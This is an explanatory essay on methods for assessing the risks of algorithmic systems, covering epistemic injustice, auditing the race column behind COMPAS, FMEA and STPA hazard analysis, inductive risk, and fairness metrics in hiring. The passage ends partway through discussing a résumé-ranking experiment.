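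Joy Buolamwini's experience with face recognition supports the second premise, as does that of Flint residents, who could tell that something was wrong with their water because they had to use it. But how much a person's position matters depends on the harm. Lead has no smell, so the residents could not tell that the water contained it. Similarly, a security engineer is better placed than a customer to notice a data leak.

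The third premise is empirical, and an organisation can check it for each project. Hanna and colleagues believe that most people in their research community are "overserved" by technology. Mohamed and colleagues cite a review which found that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented in AI ethics guidelines. Neither point shows who assessed a particular system. A disabled engineer who tests a hiring game may share some of the applicants' difficulties, but does not need the job as they do.

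The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Officials may dismiss a complaint out of prejudice, but also because they are overworked, the evidence is weak, or they want to protect their reputations. Kay and colleagues mention political manoeuvres to protect reputations in Flint. The motive matters for deciding whether Fricker's term applies, but less for risk assessment, because an ignored true report is missing from the assessment whatever the reason.

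Even without the fourth premise, the first three give an assessor good reason to seek evidence from the people affected. They don't show that those people are right about every harm, or that their reports can replace measurement. In Flint, residents' complaints were a reason to test the water, and the tests identified the lead.

### Examining a race column

ProPublica's study of COMPAS used records from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classified defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. One of the reporters told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned people to these categories. Elsewhere in the United States, the race listed in a police record may come from the person's own answer, another state database, or an officer's impression. A person's listed race sometimes differs between records in the same jurisdiction.

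An invented example shows how this could change the results. Suppose a county has records for 1,000 people who did not reoffend, and an officer decided the race of each:

| Officer's record | People | High-risk scores | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| White | 600 | 120 | 20% |

An auditor asks the same people to describe themselves. Of the 600 whom officers recorded as white, 200 call themselves Hispanic, and 60 of those 200 had high-risk scores:

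| Self-description | People | High-risk scores | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Hispanic | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| White | 400 | 60 | 15% |

The ratio between the black and white rates rises from 2 to about 2.7, even though the software and its scores are the same. The officers' column counted Hispanic defendants as white, which also hid a gap between those two groups.

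The way race is recorded can also create a gap in risk scores between racial groups. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who had been unemployed or in prison were more likely to report a darker racial category in later surveys. Suppose officers are similarly more likely to record a person of mixed parentage as black if that person has a long criminal record. A long record also raises the risk score.

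How officers record race can change an algorithm's measured false positive rates. In a hypothetical group of 500 people who did not reoffend, 200 are black, 200 are white and 100 are of mixed parentage, and 30% of each group is scored as high-risk. If officers record 24 of the 30 high-risk people of mixed parentage as black, but only 28 of the 70 others, and record the rest as white, the false positive rate is 33% (84/252) for people recorded as black and 27% (66/248) for people recorded as white, although it was 30% in all three original groups.

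An auditor could turn the theories into questions about the column, each with a possible change:

| Question | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Who supplied each entry? | Add a field for the source, and ask a sample of defendants how they describe themselves |
| Which dimension of race suits the harm? | Use observed race to study police stops, and self-classification for comparisons with the census |
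| Whom do the categories fail to describe? | Allow several answers and a written one, and review everybody under "Other" |
| Does anyone believe a defendant who disputes an entry? | Let defendants request corrections, and count refusals by group |
| Who changed an entry, when and why? | Keep a log of changes |
| Where did the categories come from? | Do not export American categories to another country without asking people there |
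| Is race the right subject, or police conduct? | Check whether the arrests came from a period of unlawful policing |

The first two questions come from critical race methodology. The third and fourth are based on Fricker's two kinds of injustice, the fifth on social transparency, and the sixth on decolonial theory.

The last question could matter most. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey of 13 jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Recording people's race more accurately would not have corrected those data.

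Some of the changes have drawbacks. Asking defendants about race more than once exposes them to further misuse of sensitive information. A small voluntary sample would limit this exposure, and if its results closely matched the officers' entries, the auditor could reasonably leave the remaining records unchanged.

The officers' judgements of race may even be the better measure for some purposes. If an auditor wants to know whether police treat people differently by appearance, observed race is more relevant than a defendant's own description. But nobody outside Broward County seems to know which of the two its race column contains.

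### Probabilities, disagreement and when to stop

Critics can fairly object that these theories produce no probabilities and no ranking of risks. The theories can still lead an assessor to a useful number. In the case of the race column, the auditor calculated the figure of 2.7 because of a question about where the entries came from. The objection about ranking is harder to answer, because an organisation with ten plausible concerns and money to address three still has to compare their likelihood and severity by some other method.

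Another objection is that a social position does not guarantee insight. Most standpoint theorists agree, which is why they treat a standpoint as something people must achieve. Applicants can be wrong about why an employer rejected them, and people sometimes accept unfair treatment as normal. An assessor should therefore check what people report. The effort may be small compared with the harm a check could prevent, as it would have been with a test of the tap water in Flint.

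People in the same group also disagree. Some philosophers propose defining a group's standpoint as whatever most of its members would say. This gives a clear answer, but it can silence a minority within the group, such as disabled women in a consultation of women. Defining a standpoint as an achievement avoids relying on a majority, but then somebody has to judge who has achieved it, and may favour people with approved opinions.

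The disagreement is often less serious for a risk assessor than it sounds. One credible report is enough to list a possible harm, even if most members of the group have never experienced it. Agreement matters more when the organisation chooses a remedy. Some defendants may want more accurate racial records, for instance, while others want the sheriff to stop recording race. A method for listing harms cannot settle that conflict, but the assessor can report both positions instead of presenting one as the community's view.

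The theories also contain no rule for when to stop asking questions. The auditor could go on to ask who designed the survey of self-descriptions, who chose the sample, and whose language the questions used. A sensible limit is to stop when no plausible answer would change the decision. If a court has promised to withdraw any tool whose false positive rate for one group is more than 1.25 times the rate for another, it does not need to know whether the true ratio is 2 or 2.7. This limit works only for questions that somebody has thought of, so the organisation also needs a way to reopen the assessment when a new kind of complaint arrives.

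### Epistemic injustice as a formula

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to make some of these wrongs measurable. They define a deficit as the distance between an ideal condition I* and the actual condition I:

Δ = |I* − I|

For testimonial injustice, the ideal is the speaker's reliability and the actual condition is the credibility listeners give the speaker. For hermeneutical injustice, the ideal is the stock of shared concepts and the actual condition is the portion a person can use. Quaresmini and colleagues write similar formulas for ten other wrongs, such as self-censorship for fear of a hostile audience.

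Suppose an employer receives 100 complaints about its hiring screen from native English speakers and 100 from other applicants. Independent investigators find that 60 complaints in each set were correct. The employer's staff had accepted 55 from the native speakers but only 30 from the others. The deficits are |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.05 and |0.60 − 0.30| = 0.30. An audit of the screen's decisions would not reveal this difference, because it arises from how staff treat complaints. The employer could measure the difference again after training its staff.

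This is an improvement, but it depends on the investigators. If they share the staff's prejudices, they will judge too many of the second group's complaints to be wrong, and the measured deficit will shrink. Quaresmini and colleagues call the validity of such stand-in measures a central challenge. They also say that a deficit does not capture the whole wrong. A listener who discounts a speaker's word out of prejudice, but happens to arrive at the right level of trust, has arguably still wronged that speaker, even though the deficit is zero.

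The formula takes the absolute value of the error, so it doesn't show whether listeners gave a speaker too much or too little credit. A speaker who deserves a credibility of 0.6 has the same deficit of 0.3 whether listeners give 0.3 or 0.9. Quaresmini and colleagues intend the testimonial formula for cases of too little credit and leave a fuller treatment of excess credit to later work. Analysts would do better to keep the sign, since too much trust in an influential user or an algorithm can be part of the problem.

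To see how credibility, attention or opportunity is spread over a whole population, they borrow indices that economists use for income. The Gini index is the average difference between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean:

G = (1 / 2N²ν̄) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |νᵢ − νⱼ|

Here νᵢ is the amount that person i has, ν̄ is the mean and N is the number of people. If three employees each receive one unit of attention and a fourth receives five, G is 24/64, or 0.375. G would be zero if all four received the same amount.

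The index stays at 0.375 whichever employee receives the five units, so it cannot show whether attention follows race or sex. A dissimilarity index can, because it measures how far two groups are separated. Quaresmini and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 simulated users of a social platform in two equal groups. Attention became more unequal overall when the platform boosted a random half of the users than when it boosted one group, but the separation between the groups increased greatly only when it boosted one group. An analyst who used the Gini index alone would have missed this separation. The simulation shows what the indices can detect, not how real platforms behave.

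Equal credibility is not always the right ideal, however. Suppose one witness deserves a credibility of 0.9 and another deserves 0.5, and a court gives both 0.7. The Gini index for credibility is zero, although the court has misjudged each witness by 0.2.

The simulation also applies the indices to users' opinions, which makes little sense because a higher score on an opinion scale doesn't mean a person has more of something good. If two people score 0.8 and 0.4 for agreement with a policy, the ratio between their scores is 2. Scoring them for disagreement instead gives 0.2 and 0.6, a ratio of 3, although neither person's opinion has changed.

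A deeper problem with the formula for hermeneutical injustice is that it measures a person's access against the concepts that society already has. In the 1960s there was no shared concept of sexual harassment, so a woman with full access to her society's concepts would have had a deficit of zero, even though Fricker used this case to explain hermeneutical injustice. An analyst could expand the ideal to include concepts that people need but do not yet have, but nobody in the 1960s could have listed them.

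## Hazard analysis borrowed from safety engineering

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to turn worries about a machine into instructions that somebody can follow and check. A team works out what people could lose, which conditions could lead to those losses, and what the designers must do to prevent them. Some researchers think the same procedure could combine the three families of methods for assessing algorithmic risk. Stakeholders would identify the losses, as in a qualitative assessment, and engineers would write requirements specific enough to test quantitatively. Epistemological theories would help to decide which harms to include.

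In their 2022 paper, Rismani and colleagues considered two techniques for this purpose: Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Engineers have used FMEA on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. A team goes through a product or process one function at a time. Here are the seven steps, with invented scores for a hiring game:

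| Step | Hiring game |
|---|---|
| 1. List what each part has to do | Record the applicant's answer |
| 2. Identify how it could go wrong | Time runs out before an applicant who knows the answer can tap it |
| 3. Describe the effect and score its severity | The screen rejects a suitable applicant: 7 |
| 4. Find the cause and score how often it occurs | The developers set the time limit by testing the game on themselves: 4 |
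| 5. List the controls that would reveal the failure and score detection | Nobody counts time-outs: 9 |
| 6. Multiply the three scores | 7 × 4 × 9 = 252 |
| 7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest products | Lengthen the limit and review time-outs every week |

Each score runs from 1 to 10, and engineers call the product of the scores the risk priority number. A failure that is hard to detect should get a high detection score, because it can keep doing damage unnoticed. The rating tables of Anderson (2001), at Louisiana Tech University, give 1 when detection is almost certain and 10 when there is almost no chance of it. O'Reilly's *Appendix 9*, from a book on process improvement, also gives higher scores to failures that are harder to detect.

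The 2022 paper by Rismani and colleagues describes the detection scale in reverse, from "least to most likely" to be detected, but still treats a higher product as a higher risk. On that scale, the unnoticed time-outs would score about 2 instead of 9, and the product would be 56. If the employer then began to review time-outs every week, the product would rise to about 224, even though the time-outs would be easier to detect. The wording is probably a mistake, but a team that followed it would put its hidden failures at the bottom of the list.

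Even when the detection scale is applied in the right direction, it needs care outside a factory. A factory inspector who finds a faulty part can stop it from reaching a customer. A weekly review of time-outs might lower the hiring game's detection score to 3 and the product to 84, but applicants may already have received their rejections before the review. The lower score is justified only if somebody can still reverse the decision.

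Multiplying the scores also hides differences that matter:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury, very rare | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Annoyed customer, fairly common | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

The scores are ranks, so multiplying them does not give an expected loss. On one of the textbook scales that Anderson reproduces, an occurrence score of 2 means one failure in 100,000 events and a score of 6 means one in 100, so a failure that is a thousand times as frequent gets a score only three times as high. On another textbook's scale, which Anderson also reproduces, a 2 means one failure in 500 million.

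According to an article in Quality Magazine, companies typically require action when the product of the three scores is above 100 and suggest it when the product is above 36. That rule would treat the injury and the annoyance the same way, and according to the article, teams using it are likely to choose the wrong problems. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence for a similar reason. A simple remedy is to keep the three scores separate and address the most severe failures first, whatever their product.

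### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The timer in the hiring game worked as the developers had set it, so "failure" is an awkward word for what happened. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents of this kind. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Ferries move cars in this way, so the rental cars would not start on arrival, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks could be found. The Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface because unfolding the legs had triggered the sensors that detect a landing. No part had broken in either case, so an analyst who examined the parts one by one might have passed them all.

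Slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, distinguish unreliable systems from unsafe ones. A hiring screen that crashes every Monday is unreliable, but it does little harm if applicants can try again on Tuesday. A screen that never crashes can still be unsafe if it rejects every applicant with a hand tremor.

STPA treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on some process and receives feedback about it. Analysts look for ways in which that control could be inadequate, in four steps:

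1. Name the losses that matter to stakeholders, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. Find the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, and derive requirements from them.

In the hiring screen example, applicants say they could lose a fair chance at a job, and managers say they could lose good staff. One hazard that could lead to both losses is that the screen rejects people for lacking something the job does not require.

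In the control structure, the head of recruitment sets the time limit and the pass mark, the screen rejects or forwards applicants, and a recruiter can reopen a rejected application. As feedback, the recruiter sees each applicant's total score, and the head of recruitment sees how quickly the company fills its vacancies. The diagram already shows a gap, because no feedback comes from rejected applicants.

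The recruiter's power to reopen an application can go wrong in several ways:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The recruiter leaves a rejection in place although the applicant's only errors were time-outs |
| Taken wrongly | The recruiter reopens applications only from people she knows |
| Taken too late | The recruiter reopens an application after the manager has hired somebody else |
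| Stopped too soon | The recruiter checks rejections in the first week and then gives up |

A recruiter may leave a bad rejection in place because she sees only a total score and cannot tell a time-out from a wrong answer, because she believes the vendor has already adjusted the game for disabled applicants, or because her boss judges her by how quickly she fills vacancies. These scenarios lead to three requirements: the screen must report time-outs separately, the recruiter must review every rejection with three or more time-outs before the job closes, and the time she spends on reviews must not count against her. An auditor can check the first two by submitting test applications with deliberate time-outs. A team using FMEA could well have found the timer problem, but would have been less likely to consider the boss's hiring-speed target.

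This analysis uses no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that failures must be random to be assigned probabilities, and that software and people do not fail randomly. They cite aircraft batteries whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Their argument seems too strong, because an employer can count how often recruiters overrule a screen, and the rate may be steady for years. The argument is more convincing where people adapt, since a rate measured while recruiters distrust a new screen may not hold once they rely on it. Leaving out probabilities also means that the analysis lists scenarios without showing which are common, so the employer needs another way to decide what to fix first.

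Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods such as fault trees had found, and many more, and took much less time and money. They helped to develop STPA, and their handbook mainly cites presentations at STPA workshops to support the claim. A later article, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), makes the more modest claim that the older tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. The ferry and the Mars lander are good evidence for this second claim.

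### What practitioners made of the two methods

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners whose work includes assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and presented both methods to them. The group included 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers from six companies, mostly large multinationals.

Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but practice was disjointed. Some participants defined risk as harm to users or society, while others defined it as a breach of the company's published principles or of human rights. Participants usually began by mapping possible harms through reading and brainstorming. Engineers then ran tests that one engineer called "bespoke for every project". Some managers also examined how product teams worked and what they intended. When a review found a problem, engineers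 tended to suggest changes to the model, while social scientists and ethicists preferred changes to the interface or to policy. The product team's priorities and resources largely determined which remedy went ahead.

Participants liked the structure of both methods. FMEA's ordered steps resembled exercises some of them already did. Participants had no trouble naming failures, though they doubted they could name them all. They found it hard to list the functions of a large model, which has no clear internal boundaries. Several pointed out that FMEA gives no guidance on how people interact with a system, or on whose losses count when analysts score an effect. Some wanted to know how far they should protect the company's interests as opposed to those of users or the public.

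Participants liked STPA because it starts with stakeholders and losses and can show how a model fits into a larger decision. But an ethicist warned that analysts would have to use simple, inadequate stand-ins for social relationships. Participants also thought STPA would need more training and more cooperation between teams, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked. They did not see how to use either method to analyse a general-purpose model with no defined use.

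Obstacles inside companies may matter more than the choice of method. Researchers gain from publishing and product teams from launching, so both can see a risk assessment as a delay. Some reviews were voluntary, and the people who found a problem often had no authority to fix it. One product manager could not say whether the research team or the product team was responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative. A research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product. Another participant saw no basis for deciding whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely, which makes FMEA's occurrence score hard to assign.

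These are first impressions, since the interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it for about ten. No participant had expertise in safety engineering or carried out a full analysis. In an earlier study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems. The 2022 interviews show that practitioners wanted a systematic procedure, but they can't show whether FMEA or STPA would find more harms than practitioners' own brainstorming.

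### Applications from 2024 to 2026

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that STPA's four steps worked for all three with some changes, which they collected in a guideline called PHASE. Its list of losses covers privacy, creativity and diversity as well as injury.

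The sepsis analysis identified problems that an accuracy test can miss. One hazard was that the training data might include information that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on such data could score well in tests but be of little use as an early warning. Another problem depended on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the alarm, it serves as feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program in effect controls the doctors. The same model could therefore lead to different unsafe actions in two hospitals, even if it were equally accurate in both.

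The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The team also tested the guideline with graduate students and revised it in response. This is reasonable evidence that people can use the method on AI systems. The team compared STPA with FMEA on the image generators and concluded that STPA was more structured and covered hazards that come from how a company organises its development work. The study did not follow the systems to see whether the predicted hazards occurred.

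A recurring complaint about STPA is that it is expensive, although its handbook claims otherwise. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o, a language model, to do much of the work for an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

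One of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated. But the three hazards they chose to design safeguards for were poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They may have chosen these as illustrations, but the method gave developers no reason to put dangerous trails ahead of poor personalisation. One suggested remedy, letting users connect their social media or fitness accounts, could create a new privacy risk.

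The later steps did reveal that one of the new safeguards, the dashboard, would be useless unless somebody had a duty to check it. Hong and colleagues present their work as a position paper with a single example and do not test whether the generated hazards are complete or important. Generating 1,159 hazards takes little effort, but people still have to decide which of them matter.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (August 2026) is the most relevant study for hiring. In it, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues adapted preliminary hazard analysis, an older and simpler technique, to look for unfairness in whole processes. They applied it to recruitment at a Belgian-based machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a Swiss university school with about 150. They interviewed human resources managers, drew a diagram of each process and asked the managers to correct it.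 Two analysts then separately marked possible hazards on printed copies and compared notes.

They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. Most did not involve an algorithm. For example, internal candidates could get a job without being compared with anyone else, and tired reviewers could judge later applications differently from earlier ones. One hazard at the school arose only with chatbots. If recruiters generate interview questions with a language model, applicants who practise with the same model may have an advantage.

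The two analysts independently agreed on only 7 of the 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 at the school, although they kept all the others after discussion. This overlap gives a rough estimate of how many they missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. At the manufacturer, one analyst found 9 hazards and the other found 13, including 7 of the first analyst's 9. If the second analyst found seven-ninths of all the hazards, the total would be about 17. The same calculation for the school also gives about 17, which suggests that the analysts missed two or three hazards in each process. They probably missed more, because two people with similar training are likely to overlook the same things.

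Broccia and colleagues rate risks in words, using a table that combines impact with likelihood. This avoids FMEA's multiplication but keeps its main weakness, which is that very different risks can get the same rating. A rare hazard with critical impact, such as structural unfairness or a breach of the law, is rated "medium", and so is a minor unfairness built into the process. Broccia and colleagues did not test whether different analysts would give the same ratings.

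Three people judged the results. The manufacturer's director accepted most of the hazards as realistic, in a session that allowed about two minutes for each hazard and its remedy. She rejected a standard application form because it would make the company's first contact with applicants feel like policing, though she called the hazard it was meant to address "super realistic". The school's two managers made more corrections, pointing out, for instance, that somebody was already responsible for overseeing the appointment of professors. They also mentioned informal personnel cases that fell outside the process in the diagram, so the analysts could not have found hazards in them.

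The managers said the exercise made them think about risks they had not examined before. Neither organisation put the proposed remedies into practice for the study, so their effect on fairness is unknown. The researchers did not consult any applicants.

### Who lists the losses

STPA starts with stakeholders' losses but has no rule about who must name them. In the Dutch sepsis study, the analyst worked from published articles and conversations with two people who had helped to build the program. The analysis lists the babies' parents as stakeholders but leaves parents and nurses out of the control diagram for simplicity, so it cannot include a scenario in which a parent notices something wrong and nobody listens.

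The PHASE guideline also has a worked example about COMPAS, which lists four losses: Northpointe's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. A defendant might have listed months in prison first, or the loss of a job and home that could come with them. "Justice" may be meant to cover these, but an analyst who groups them together is less likely to look for the separate ways each could happen. Although the example is only a teaching aid, it shows how easily the interests of companies and officials can fill a short list of losses.

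Rismani and colleagues defend the method by arguing that an explicit list of losses makes omissions visible and open to challenge. They admit that analysts' values affect the result, and recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds. An explicit list is easier to challenge than an unstated assumption, but only people who see the list and know what should be on it can notice a missing loss. A rejected applicant or a defendant will normally never see it.

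The guideline recommends four to six losses and no more than ten, whereas Hong and colleagues had 145 for a hiking app. Whoever shortens a long list decides which harms the rest of the analysis will cover. An organisation could ask affected people to draft their own losses before its staff draw the system's boundary. It could then record who proposed each loss, which ones it removed and why.

Hazard analysis cannot resolve objections to using a system at all. The 2022 paper gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. Hazard analysis might make the software marginally safer, but could not settle whether anyone should automate such a judgement. The tenants who opposed facial recognition in their building had the same kind of objection, and an analyst who treated it as a requirement for better cameras would have misunderstood them.

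STPA can handle other epistemological questions well once somebody has raised them. For example, if an officer decides what to enter in the race column of Broward County's records, the officer is a controller and the database is the controlled process. An unsafe action would be to enter a category that the defendant would dispute, and a likely loss scenario is that the defendant never sees the entry. The resulting requirement is to show defendants their records and let them ask for corrections. The guideline's COMPAS example includes the hazard that the data might not cover some racial groups, but it takes the groups themselves as given.

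## How far risk numbers depend on value judgements

An organisation that has agreed which losses matter must still decide how much risk of each to accept. People disagree about whether numbers help with that decision. Critics say that analysts hide moral choices in their calculations and that outsiders mistake those choices for facts. Some engineers take a similar view of their own field. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) treats risk as social and political.

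Defenders of risk numbers reply that stating a number forces people to make the value judgement openly. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a method for certifying AI systems. Certification cannot start until somebody outside the company has stated δ, the failure rate that society accepts for a particular use. Nobody can work out δ from the training data or the system's behaviour, so people have to argue about it. The figure and its justification then go on a record that affected people can challenge.

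Publishing δ makes one choice visible, but it is harder to tell how many other choices went into the risk number before anyone compared it with δ.

### The argument from inductive risk

The critics' argument is older than machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave its best-known version, which Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, sets out in four steps:

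1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that its probability is high enough.
3. Deciding what is high enough requires a value judgement.
4. Therefore scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one might be wrong, a danger the philosopher Carl Hempel later called inductive risk. Rudner compared testing a drug for a lethal ingredient with checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so the tester should demand more certainty. He also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they set off the first atomic bomb.

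The third step is easy to show with a hiring screen that estimates each applicant's probability p of being able to do the job. Let a be the cost of rejecting a suitable applicant and b the cost of interviewing an unsuitable one. Rejecting the applicant costs p × a on average, and interviewing costs (1 − p) × b. The employer should therefore interview whenever

p > b / (a + b)

If interviewing a weak applicant is as bad as overlooking a good one, the cut-off for an interview is 0.5. If overlooking a good applicant is four times as bad, the cut-off is 0.2. An applicant with a 0.3 probability of being good is rejected under the first cut-off but gets an interview under the second, although the estimate of her ability is the same.

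Many developers use a cut-off of 0.5 without discussing how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds this cut-off well motivated if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful and the prediction model is correctly specified. Medical panels generally choose other cut-offs when one mistake is more harmful than the other. For example, according to the paper, colorectal cancer screening recommendations imply a higher cut-off for people aged 76 to 85 than for people aged 50 to 75.

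### Reporting the probability and leaving the choice to others

Jeffrey (1956) gave the standard reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses. In his example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children. The hypothesis doesn't specify the intended use, so a single verdict of "accepted" cannot suit both. If scientists report a probability instead, each user can decide whether it is high enough. Similarly, a vendor could give employers each applicant's p and let them choose their own cut-offs.

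Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is p. This answer seems weak, because an analyst can report a range, or a curve like Kaplan and Garrick's, and any remaining judgement is usually much smaller than the judgement about whether to approve a drug.

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that analysts have already made many judgement calls by the time they have a probability to report, and that people who see only the final figure cannot undo those judgements.

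Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats different doses for two years, then examined the rats' organs for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results from the female rats' livers. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides three times, for Dow in 1978, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted on the slides and called four votes out of seven a consensus. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this last count.

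A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide cancerous will tend to exaggerate the danger and cause needless costs for industry, while calling them all harmless will tend to understate the danger and put the public at risk. Douglas supports hiding the doses from the pathologists, but this could not fully work here because the rats on the two higher doses also had visible liver damage.

The size of the study, which had only about 50 female rats at each dose, involved a similar judgement. If a dose gave cancer to one rat in 100, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 50 developed it as a result (0.99⁵⁰). An analyst might then report that the dose had no observable effect, when the study was too small to detect one. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats.

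Douglas thinks values properly affect how much evidence to demand and which mistakes to guard against, but she does not think that wanting a result is evidence for it. Her argument therefore allows a version of Jeffrey's advice. Analysts could publish the cancer risks that follow from each of the three readings of the slides, which would leave more of the choice to regulators, as Jeffrey wanted.

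*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning. It discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific contest in which researchers tried to predict how people's lives would turn out, with poor results. Officials who wrongly conclude from this that lives are unpredictable may pass up policies that would have helped people, while those who wrongly conclude that lives are highly predictable may waste public money and harm the people they meant to help. The paper concludes that it is reasonable to treat the results as a serious caveat for algorithmic policies.

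Rudner concluded that scientists become more objective by stating precisely which value judgements they have made. This is closer to the defenders' position than his role in the dispute suggests.

### When cost stands in for need

Some value judgements come even earlier, when developers decide what to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies construct validity, an idea from the social sciences, to machine learning. Nobody can observe health need, creditworthiness or fairness directly, so developers have to choose something they can record and assume that it corresponds to the concept.

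Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several tests, including whether a measure covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept, and what happens when people start to use it. A measure can pass one test and fail another. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high will agree with an accurate one about which of two rooms is warmer, but it will mislead a nurse checking for fever.

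In the best-known failure, American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The programmes were for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Although sick people tend to cost more, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores.

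In a 2019 study of patients at a large hospital, published in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a risk score used to select patients for a programme of extra help. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

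The algorithm's flaw was that it used spending as a measure of need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked its calibration against cost would have found little wrong, and more cost data would not have helped.

Critics can fairly cite this case, because the developers' choice looked like a technical detail but had serious moral consequences. But the researchers discovered the problem by counting illnesses and comparing the counts with the scores. They had both the scores and the medical records, which outside researchers seldom get. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity in chronic conditions by 84%. So quantitative methods can reveal a bad value judgement if somebody has data on what the score is meant to represent, as well as on the proxy used for it.

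### What hiring studies report

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, checked which of 21 fairness metrics from an earlier survey of algorithmic hiring express a probability. (The number is 22 in the abstract, but the paper lists 21.) A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1.

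Twenty of the 21 metrics failed this test. The selection-rate ratio, for example, lies between 0 and 1, but a ratio of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of anything happening. Wilson and colleagues classify these 20 as measures of severity because they measure the size of a disparity, not its likelihood. The remaining metric measures how well a classifier could predict a protected characteristic, such as an applicant's sex, from the other information in an application.

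This count is a less serious criticism than it seems, because an analyst can turn a severity measure into a probability by calculating how often it crosses a threshold. Wilson and colleagues do this later in the same paper.

More worryingly, they also found that 21 of the 28 reported sets of results that used these metrics gave only single figures, with no indication of how much they might vary. Suppose two screens each have an average selection-rate ratio of 0.85, which passes the 80% comparison, and each screen's ratios for different jobs follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 0.05 for the first screen and 0.10 for the second, the ratio falls below 0.8 for about 16% of jobs with the first and about 31% with the second. An employer who knew only the averages could not tell the two screens apart.

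### One dataset and two thresholds

Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed a 2024 experiment, run by two of them, in which language models ranked résumés for real job descriptions. The experimenters had given anonymous résumés names that suggested Black men, Black women, white men or white women, so that equally qualified candidates appeared to belong to different groups.

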